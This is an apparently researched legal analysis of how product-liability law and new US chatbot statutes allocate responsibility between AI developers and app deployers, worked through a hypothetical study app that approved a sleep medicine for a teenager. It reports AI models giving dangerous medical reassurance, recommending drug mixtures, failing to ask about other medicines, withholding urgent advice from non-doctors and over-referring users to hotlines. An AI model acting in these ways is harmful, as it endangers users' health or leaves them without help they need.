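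A developer would usually avoid responsibility under the first condition, because a general model can work without an app that forgets users' medicines. Kavanaugh also observed that the supplier of a part may know only that customers could use it in many ways. That is true of a developer that sees nothing of an app, but less so of one that receives the app's system prompt with every request.

### Raw material or finished part

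A developer would like a court to treat its model like Teflon, a general-purpose material that other companies build into their own products, while an injured user would compare it to a faulty brake, a part that is itself defective. Which comparison fits better depends partly on how the developer supplied the model.

| | Teflon film | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Very wide | Very wide | Very wide |
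| Who chooses the final use | The buyer | The deployer, within the developer's terms | The deployer, within any licence terms |
| What the supplier can change after supply | Nothing | The model, its filters and the customer's access | Nothing in copies already downloaded |
| Whether a safer version would still be the same product | No, according to the courts | Often, since retraining can change one habit | Often, but only before release |
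| What reaches the injured person | Film that the buyer laminated into an implant | Usually the model's own words | The model's own words, perhaps after retraining by the deployer |

The first two rows favour the developer. A model that summarises invoices well doesn't become defective when someone puts it in a toy, and the developer cannot be an expert in every field where the model is used, from toys to jaw surgery.

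The last two rows favour the user. Courts excused DuPont partly because no safer Teflon existed, but a developer can train a model to ask about other medicines without making it worse at summarising invoices. The Teflon also only wore out in the jaw, whereas a model answers questions about medicines. If an answer is dangerous, the developer cannot easily argue that the deployer misused a harmless material.

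A raw material can also be defective in itself. In an article on suppliers' liability, Fischer (2002) cites the Restatement's example of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic, whose supplier would be liable to the person who drank the coffee. A model's flaws usually fall somewhere between the arsenic and Teflon examples. A tendency to approve medicines without asking questions does no harm in an invoicing program, but it could endanger users of any app that takes health questions.

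A court can therefore assess the particular behaviour that caused the injury rather than the whole model. If that behaviour would be dangerous in most apps where users are likely to encounter it, the model looks like a defective part. If it became dangerous only because of one app's unusual design, the developer should have the same protection as DuPont.

### The component rule in the study app case

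The firm's code left the antidepressant out of the request, which is a defect in how the firm integrated the model. The developer had no part in writing or reviewing that code, so the girl would lose under the second part of section 5 unless she found evidence that the developer was more closely involved, such as emails showing that its engineers designed the app's memory.

The user's better argument is that the model itself was defective because it approved a medicine without asking what else she was taking. She should focus on the missing question rather than the "yes", because after *Garcia* a developer would argue that the answer was expression, not a product, whereas a missing safety step looks more like a design choice. She could also show that the question would probably have helped, since she had already told the app about her antidepressant once.

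The developer might object that the question would be a nuisance to customers, such as pharmacies, that already send a full list of medicines. This would be a good argument against always asking, but the model could ask only when the list is missing.

An expert could add the antidepressant to the original request and send it to the same version of the model many times. If the model still usually answered yes, it would be hard to deny that the model was defective, and the firm's code would matter less. If it usually gave a proper warning, the developer could compare itself to Komatsu, whose presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left its factory. The girl would answer that a model for general use should allow for missing details.

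If the developer's tests had shown that the model often failed to ask, and the developer sold access to a twelve-person firm without telling the firm about the results, the girl could rely on the exception for suppliers with superior knowledge. DuPont, by contrast, told its customers about the studies that worried it.

With a hosted model, a court would probably let a jury decide whether the developer had supplied a defective part. The developer could have corrected the model at any time, including during the six weeks between the girl's two messages.

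Her claim would be harder to win if the firm had downloaded the weights. The developer would cite Conway's remark that making technology public is not the same as supplying a component. The comparison is imperfect, because Conway was discussing similar technology and the firm would be running the developer's actual model. Even so, the claim would depend on what the developer knew, or should have known, when it released the weights. The firm would at least have an exact copy of the model for the expert to test, whereas only the developer can reproduce an old version of a hosted model.

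If the firm had also retrained the downloaded model, the expert should test the original version with the same question. If the original's reply includes a question about other medicines and the retrained version's does not, the model was not defective when the developer supplied it.

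## Choosing between warnings and safeguards, and where to put each

Under American products liability law, having warned people is only a limited defense for a company accused of supplying an unsafe app. The firm behind the study app might point to a line on the screen saying that AI makes mistakes, and the developer might point to its terms.

Under comment l to section 2 of the 1998 products liability Restatement, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of its product should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. People may not see a warning, may pay it no attention, or may have little reason to follow it. The comment gives the example of a worker who slips while jumping onto the back of a moving rubbish truck and loses a foot in the compactor. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but a warning can't stop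 someone from losing their balance, so the worker may still argue that the truck needed a guard.

The 1965 Restatement was more favorable to sellers. It let them assume that people would read and follow an adequate warning, and it did not consider a product defective if it was safe when used as the warning directed. Some courts still cite that passage, so a lawyer should check which version the relevant state follows.

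Even the newer rule may require only a good warning when no reasonable safer design exists, as with an unavoidable side effect of a useful drug.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. According to the complaint, as summarised in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, ChatGPT told Winters that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It gave him a "personalized recovery plan" and repeatedly assured him that his dizziness, unstable blood pressure and tender groin were not serious. Quartz (2026) also reports an allegation that ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and seek professional help only after eight to ten more episodes. In July 2025 a massive blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him, and his doctors attributed it to his long immobility.

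OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor and points to terms against relying on it alone for medical guidance, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

If the court follows comment l, those terms will not defeat the design claim. Winters would have to show that OpenAI could reasonably have built something safer, such as a model that sends a person with these symptoms to a doctor. He asks the court to make ChatGPT end conversations in medical emergencies and refuse to diagnose or treat anyone. He also wants comprehensive warnings and the destruction of GPT-4o, the model he used.

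The terms could still help OpenAI against the failure-to-warn claim, or support an argument that Winters was partly at fault. But the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers diminished over time. If the allegation matches the logs, the warnings were weakest when Winters had come to depend on the advice.

In *Defensive AI*, Gringras compares such terms to a sign at a school crossing that disclaims responsibility for pedestrians while a uniformed guard stands beside it. The comparison comes from *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), in which New York City was liable after a car hit a child at a crossing where the guard parents relied on had failed to appear. Gringras concludes that the terms are "not a serious defence". That seems right for a sentence in a contract that few users read, especially if the product then offers a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A clear warning next to the answer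 would deserve more weight.

The case has joined the other ChatGPT suits in San Francisco, and no court has yet ruled on whether the design was defective.

### How often models warn about medical advice

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from five companies on 500 common medical questions, asking each question three times. It looked for disclaimers that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The only 2022 model included one in 26.3% of its answers. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Questions about medicines and drug interactions, like the one the girl asked, had the lowest rate of any category, 2.5% across all years.

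*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Four models answered 227 real patient questions, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a medical professional. The advice was stronger in more urgent cases.

The results differ largely because the studies used different definitions. Sharma and colleagues did not count "see your doctor" as a disclaimer, while Reis and colleagues counted both disclaimers and referrals. Models seem to have stopped describing their own limits but still send people to doctors, which is probably more useful. But the patients in the second study were describing undiagnosed symptoms, so the 97% figure may not apply to someone who asks whether to add a medicine.

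Both teams used the developers' APIs, so their results are close to what a deployer would receive before adding anything of its own. Newer models may behave differently. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 test on low back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images.

A disclaimer also helps little if it appears as often on good answers as on bad ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, it found almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

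### Whether warnings change what people do

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and then answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context.

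The reminder made people better at telling which advice to follow on the logic questions, but not on the bean estimates. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46.1% after people saw the advice. It would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, so they still followed much bad advice and ignored much good advice. Bo and colleagues also caution that users may stop noticing a reminder that appears every time.

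Other experiments had similar results. *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study of medical advice, found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people wanted a second opinion, and concluded that they are "not reliable safeguards against over-reliance". In *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice, but only one of the four experiments showed a benefit.

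*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A banner saying only that they were talking to an AI made no significant difference to their opinion of the chatbot. Stronger banners, which disclosed the flattery and in one version its effects, slightly reduced trust, by at most 0.18 standard deviations. They had little effect on how far people accepted the chatbot's advice.

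Warnings may still be useful. Most of the warnings in these experiments were general, and a specific one might work better. "Don't take this with an antidepressant until you have asked a pharmacist" gives a person something to do. But a company can only show that warning to the right user if its software can connect the user's question with the antidepressant they take, and a company that has built such software has already built much of the safeguard.

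The experiments are also of limited relevance to teenagers. Bo and colleagues' participants averaged 43.5 years old and typically finished in under ten minutes. A 15-year-old who has used an app for months might respond differently.

### Reminders that can hurt isolated users

Some laws now require chatbots to remind users that they are not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius thinks it is a mistake to expect much benefit for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to.

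Reminding a lonely person that they are talking to a chatbot could deepen the distress that led them to it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that the risk probably depends on the topic, and that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations.

This is an argument, not a trial result, and the researchers who make it want studies of the best wording and of how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). Until those studies exist, a company has reason to treat a reminder during a crisis differently from one during homework. Someone in distress needs a way to reach another person, and a bare statement that the chatbot is a machine does not provide one.

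### Safeguards also fail

The weakness of warnings does not prove that safeguards work. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protective settings and features for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after.

Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for crisis help. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

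| What the answer did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for prompts about substance use. ChatGPT also improved by consistently refusing sexual role-play, and reviewers judged much of the content of its crisis answers to be clinically sound.

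ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, virtually every answer to the crisis prompts included at least one, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. This matters beyond mental health, because questions prompt users to supply information they have left out.

The testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert, and alerts arrived only for accounts that the testers had used for weeks. The testers also sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, in which they mentioned middle school and even said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies referred to the stated age, but the teenage settings never switched on.

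OpenAI disputes the findings. The company said much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The group replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and stood by its interpretation. OpenAI's point is still a good reason to discount the results from the newest accounts, but it does not explain the missing hotlines or the failure to detect age. The two rounds of tests also took place weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model may explain part of the difference. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews.

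The problem affects more than one company. Common Sense Media (2025) had earlier found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all failed to recognise mental health conditions common among young people. Another weakness of parental controls is that most families do not understand them or never turn them on, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

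A safeguard that sometimes fails may still be a reasonable design, because the law compares it with the available alternatives. But advertising the safeguard can make its failures more harmful. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents would take OpenAI's announcements to mean that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble. A parent who believes that may watch less closely, so a safeguard that rarely works could leave a child worse off than no safeguard.

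### Safeguards that withhold too much

A safeguard can also hurt people by keeping information from them. Gringras tested six leading models and found that they gave physicians important medical information but withheld it from other people who described the same symptoms. A user with signs of a tumour might hear that headaches are common and leave reassured.

Gringras argues that this is a design defect, and one unusually easy to prove, because the model already gives the fuller answer when the user appears to be a doctor. A developer could reply that doctors can better interpret a list of alarming possibilities. That would justify a gentler explanation for other users, but it is a poor reason to leave out the advice to get an urgent scan.

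This complicates the order that Winters wants. A flat refusal to discuss diagnosis would have spared him the recliner advice, but it might also stop a model from telling someone else to go to hospital. A refusal with a clear referral avoids much of this problem, as long as the model does not refer everyone. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed them. Teenagers who see a hotline that often may ignore it when they need it.

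Asking the user a question is often better than refusing or guessing. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomised Oxford study of more than 1,200 participants in which people using chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time. The same chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers supplied the full details. Users had left out symptoms, and the chatbots had not asked about them.

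### Comparing the cost of each safeguard

Once a court or legislature has chosen a safeguard, it can ask which company could provide it for less. Lawyers call that company the least-cost avoider, an idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. The duty to build the safeguard should go to that company, provided the safeguard costs less than the harm it prevents.

The following figures are invented. They assume that 1,000 apps run on the same model and that each safeguard works by itself, whichever company builds it.

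| | Cost to the developer | Cost to the deployers | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for dangerous drug interactions | $2 million, once | $20,000 per app, $20 million in all | $8 million |
| Recall of a medicine the user has mentioned | $30 million | $1,000 per app, $1 million in all | $5 million |

The developer should build the interaction check because it costs $2 million and prevents $8 million of harm, a gain of $6 million. If every deployer built its own, they would together spend $12 million more than they saved. The suit over Sam Nelson's death concerns a failure of this kind. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT "actively recommended" a dangerous mixture.

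Deployers should be responsible for retrieving a medicine stored in their databases. Each one knows how its own database works and can add the medicine to the request at a cost of $1,000. The developer would have to connect its model to 1,000 different databases, which would cost far more than the $5 million of harm.

If the law put the first duty on deployers, any of them could argue, correctly on these figures, that it was reasonable not to build the interaction check, which costs a deployer $20,000 and prevents an average of $8,000 of harm per app. If the developer had no duty, nobody would build the check, even though it is worth four times its cost when the developer builds it.

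Whether the developer should build the check depends on how many apps use its model. The developer can build it more cheaply than the deployers once there are more than 100 apps, but at $8,000 of harm per app, the check is worth its cost only when there are more than 250. A developer with a handful of customers therefore has a better excuse for not building it than one with thousands.

Averages can hide large differences between apps, though. An app that summarises invoices will almost never get a question about medicines, while an app for teenagers may get one every day. If the expected harm in one app were $50,000, its deployer should spend $20,000 on a check when the developer has not provided one, or block questions about medicines if that is cheaper.

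Real cases will rarely have such clear numbers, and each company will overstate its own costs. The comparison helps decide who should build a safeguard. After Marshall's ruling in the solvent case, however, it does not help decide whether a supplier could rely on someone else to warn.

### When neither safeguard works alone

In the study app case, the two safeguards may depend on each other. A drug-interaction check needs the names of both medicines, and sending the antidepressant's name with the question helps only if the model, or some other software, recognises the danger. Suppose the two safeguards together prevent $13 million of harm but neither prevents any alone. The cheapest way to get that benefit is for the developer to spend $2 million and the deployers $1 million. There is no longer a single least-cost avoider, so both sides should have a duty.

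Each side also needs to know what the other is doing. The developer should tell deployers what its check requires, such as a list of medicines in a particular format, because otherwise it wastes most of the money it spent building the check. Deployers should send that list and test that the check responds to it.

If both companies do nothing, each can argue that its failure made no difference. The firm could say the model would have missed the interaction anyway, and the developer could say it never received the name of the antidepressant. Taken literally, both arguments succeed and the girl recovers no damages. Law teachers discuss the same puzzle using the example of a driver who never touches the brake pedal in a car with faulty brakes.

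When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, many courts hold anyone who carelessly started one of them liable. A court could treat two missing safeguards the same way, since either omission alone would have let the injury happen. Some judges may resist extending the rule from acts to omissions, but without it, each company could escape liability because the other was careless too.

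### How a weak rule for deployers can lower safety

A legislature might prefer to regulate only the deployers, because they choose how a model is used and deal with the public. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a weak rule that applies only to deployers makes products less safe.

In the simplest version, one developer raises a product's safety from zero to some level, and one deployer may then raise it further. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company pays for its own work, and the cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. Both know the rules in advance and never break them. If either walks away, neither earns anything.

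If revenue equals the final level of safety and the two companies split it equally, the deployer's profit is half of the final level minus the square of what it adds. The deployer does best by adding 0.25. The developer expects this and also does best by adding 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. If the developer did less, the deployer would not make up the difference, and both would lose revenue.

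Suppose the law requires only deployers to reach 0.49. The developer can then stop all safety work, because the deployer must reach 0.49 anyway and still makes a tiny profit. The table shows the results of this example and of a stricter rule that covers both companies.

| | No rule | Deployer must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
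| Safety added by deployer | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Deployer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

The drop in safety is small, but the deployer now does all the work and loses nearly all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule for deployers will backfire in this way. A rule that requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without it cannot backfire.

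Under the rule covering both companies, safety doubles and both companies earn more. They could not have reached this result through a promise alone, because the deployer moves last and would save money by doing less than it had agreed. The rule makes the promise believable. In a more complex example with three deployers, a rule covering only deployers lowers safety in two of the three products.

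This theoretical result depends on its assumptions. In practice, buyers may not notice safety or pay more for it, and companies do break rules. The most important assumption here is that a deployer can replace whatever safety work the developer leaves out. That is roughly true of a filter or a drug-interaction check, which either company could build, but less true of retraining a model whose weights only the developer has. If the developer doesn't do that retraining, the deployer may be able to comply only by blocking the use or leaving the market.

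The model also concerns regulation, not lawsuits, but a court that expected a little care from deployers and none from developers might create the same incentive. The developer could then leave the problem to its customers, many of which are as small as the firm in the study app case.

### Warnings and safeguards in the study app case

A notice in the app that AI makes mistakes would probably not protect the firm from a design claim, because the firm could have blocked questions about medicines or told the model about the girl's antidepressant when it sent her question. Telling the model would have cost the firm $1,000 on the invented figures. The developer's terms would give the developer even less protection, because the girl never agreed to them and they did not mention medicines.

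Both companies might point to the sleep medicine's box, which may have advised asking a doctor or pharmacist before combining the medicine with other drugs. That advice could reduce the damages the girl recovers if a careful 15-year-old would have read it. But she had asked the app whether she could combine them and it answered yes, which may have given her a reason to ignore the box.

### Where to put each safeguard

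The table assumes a hosted model and a separate deployer. With downloaded weights, most of the developer's continuing work passes to the deployer.

| Safeguard | Who should provide it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Developer for dangers common to most apps; deployer for its own audience | The developer can train the model once for every app, but only the deployer knows that its users are teenagers or patients |
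| Age signals | Both | The deployer can tell the model that a user is a minor, and the developer must make the model respond safely to that information |
| Age checks | Deployer | It has the user's account and designs the sign-up screen, while the developer normally has no contact with the user |
| Crisis referral | Both | The developer can train the model to recognise a crisis and suggest a helpline; the deployer can show a local number or contact a parent |
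| Memory | Whichever company stores the facts, usually the deployer | Recalling a fact is cheap for the company that holds it and expensive for anyone else |
| Monitoring | Both | The developer can spot a fault that recurs across many apps, and the deployer can spot a pattern in one person's use |
| Notices | Developer to deployers; deployer to users | The developer knows how its model fails, and the deployer can put a specific warning on the screen when it matters |

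## Checking what legislation has already assigned

Legislators have already assigned some of these safeguards to either the developer or the deployer. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 US states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers by June 2026. To use one of these laws, a lawyer has to establish whom it binds, what it requires for vulnerable users, who can enforce it and when it takes effect.

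### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors.

The law binds the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. That covers a deployer, and also a developer that offers its own companion chatbot to the public. It probably doesn't cover a developer that only sells API access, because its customer makes the platform available.

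An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- tell users it knows are minors that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break
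- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law leaves an operator's other legal duties in place, so an injured user can bring a negligence claim as well.

A companion chatbot is one that gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that companies may be unsure whether this definition covers general-purpose products. The study app would probably qualify because it offers chat as well as homework help and remembers what users tell it. But none of the duties in SB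 243 concerns medicines, so the law would do little for the girl.

### Adam's Law

California's SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, goes much further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The law again binds operators, who must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. If it admits children, it must also limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, settings that only a parent can change.

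Under the legislation, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents in such cases, which omits the second option. If an operator later learns that conversations with the chatbot led to a death or serious self-harm, it must also notify a parent where practicable.

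Three provisions bear on the study app case:

- **Memory.** An operator must turn off a child's "persistent conversational memory" by default. The definition excludes information needed for the child's safety, so the firm could not claim that the law had stopped it from using its record of the antidepressant.
- **Medical advice.** An operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is a regulated medical device. The girl could argue that approving a sleep medicine amounts to treatment. The firm would say that it was only answering a question.
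- **Protective design.** An operator must add design features that relate to the risks it has identified. If the firm's own assessment had mentioned dangerous combinations of medicines, the lack of any safeguard would be hard to defend.

A child who suffers actual harm can sue over a breach of any of these provisions, but not over a poor risk assessment. This gives an operator some reason to keep its assessment narrow, since it has no duty to add a design feature for a risk it never identified. Public prosecutors can enforce the whole law, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

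Small firms get little relief. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from independent audits until 2032, but the other duties apply even to a twelve-person company.

The timetable also seems to leave a gap in the first half of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminders. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, and nothing in the text delays the deletion, but the replacement duties start six months later. In between, operators may have no specific statutory duty to remind children to take breaks, although the suicide protocol continues to apply to all users.

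### No defence that the AI acted on its own

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 is one of the few AI statutes that clearly reaches both companies in the study app case. Neither could argue that it isn't liable because nobody had told the model to answer yes. But the statute removes only that argument and creates no new duty. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault, so the developer could still blame the firm's code and the firm could still blame the model.

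### The pause on AI chatbot toys

California's SB 867 bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot. It defines a toy as a physical product for use in play by children under 16. The ban expires on 1 January 2031, but the bill's text gives no start date (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) lists the bill as non-urgent, so under the usual rule the ban should begin on 1 January 2027.

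The ban covers toymakers and shops. It does not mention the companies that supply the models, so a developer whose model is used in a banned toy would not normally be in breach. An injured person can sue under the same provision that applies to SB 243. Sellers may argue that a toy with no memory of earlier conversations cannot "sustain a relationship" and so contains no companion chatbot.

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, justifies the moratorium by pointing to toys that discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that the ban could catch educational products and only postpones the problem, because legislators will be no closer to safety rules when it expires. That is a fair criticism of a ban by itself. But as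 long as parents and reporters cannot find out who made some of these toys, a safety standard seems hard to enforce against their makers.

### States that shield the developer

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Both add limits on techniques that keep users engaged. Like SB 243, both allow private lawsuits, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The Rest of the West*.

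Several other states explicitly treat developers and operators differently. Idaho's law, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, creates no liability for the developer of a model when a third-party operator's chatbot breaks the rules. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $500,000 per operator or actual damages, whichever is greater. It also bars the use of its provisions to support a private claim "under any other law", which would make it difficult for an injured child to rely on a violation as proof of negligence.

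Nebraska passed a similar law in the same bill as rules on farm data ownership (Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026)). A legislative committee's summary describes the same shield for developers, ban on private lawsuits and start date.

The Iowa Legislature's bill is worded more narrowly, so that a developer is not liable "solely because" a third party used its model to create or train a chatbot. That leaves room to argue that a developer is liable if it did something more, such as ignoring reports that a customer's app was harming children.

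These shields protect developers only from the duties that the chatbot laws create. A developer in Idaho can still face an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product. Its lawyers could more plausibly argue that the shield shows whom the legislature considered responsible than that it grants general immunity.

An amendment in the South Dakota Legislature would instead shield the developer of an app that offers a third party's conversational AI service as a feature but is not itself such a service. A homework app with a small chat window might qualify, but the study app might not, because chat is one of its two main functions. If the amendment became law, a company could be responsible for a chatbot in Idaho but not for the same chatbot in South Dakota.

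Colorado's law on conversational AI services takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers companies that develop such a service and make it publicly available, and companies that offer one to consumers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises their duties, which include estimating users' ages by commercially reasonable methods, maintaining a suicide protocol, and not presenting the chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. A developer that only sells API access would probably not be covered, because it does not offer the service to the public.

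An April version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) exempted narrow educational tools for use in schools, unless their makers designed them to simulate emotional companionship. The firm's lawyer should check whether the final text kept this exemption, although it would be a poor fit for an app that teenagers use at home for general chat.

State laws that cover only operators resemble the weak deployer-only rule that Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modelled. These laws require crisis referrals and disclosures, which an operator can mostly provide itself, so the risk that developers will do less is probably modest. The risk would be greater if a state required operators to prevent dangerous medical advice and required nothing of the developer.

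### The AI LEAD Act

The main federal bill on this question, the *AI LEAD Act*, takes nearly the opposite approach. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It is not law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill treats AI systems as products, which would end the dispute over whether software counts as one. Section 101 gives an injured person four possible claims against a developer:

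- careless design
- careless instructions or warnings
- failure to match an express promise about the product
- strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product

For a design claim, the person must usually meet the 1998 Restatement's test of a reasonable alternative design, but not if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". A court may also infer a defect from the circumstances if the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, a rule that resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. A developer need not warn about an obvious danger, but the bill presumes that no danger is obvious to a user under 18.

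Section 102 treats a deployer as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification must be a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A use that the developer intended is neither a modification nor a misuse. If the developer never specified an intended use, a court infers one from the system's target market and how the developer distributed it.

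Section 201 bars contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm, both in agreements between the developer and the deployer and in the terms that users accept.

Under section 302, a court must dismiss a deployer from the case, on request, if the developer is a party, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can pay, and if section 102 does not apply. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is also liable for the developer's share of fault, and can try to recover the money later.

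Under these rules, the firm behind the study app might escape the federal claim. It did not alter the model, and nothing suggests that it intentionally misused it. The developer never asked who the app was for, so it would struggle to show that an app for teenagers was outside the intended use. Its rule about minors would not help, because the developer wrote it expecting some customers to serve them. The bill could therefore release the company that knew the users were teenagers, which was what made the question dangerous.

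The bill's wording also allows a different result. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system, and an "artificial intelligence system" includes an application that uses machine learning to make recommendations. On that reading, the firm is the developer of the study app, and the company that trained the model is the developer of the model. Section 101 would then apply directly to both. The firm would reply that this makes section 102 almost pointless, since most companies that build products on a model write some code. Congress could prevent the argument by stating whether the app and the model are separate products.

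Dismissal would also end only the federal claim. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states provide stronger protections. The girl could probably still sue the firm for negligence under state law, though the firm would argue that such a claim conflicts with section 302.

Two further provisions favour young claimants. The four-year limit for suing would not start until a child turns 18, and the bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier.

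### The Illinois bills

Two Illinois General Assembly bills from 5 February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (SB 3502) and the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (SB 3590), adapt the federal text. They have different titles and sponsors but the same provisions.

| | AI LEAD Act | SB 3502 and SB 3590 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective product | Yes | No |
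| When a deployer is liable as a developer | Substantial modification or intentional misuse | Material and substantial change, or intentional misuse contrary to an express warranty |
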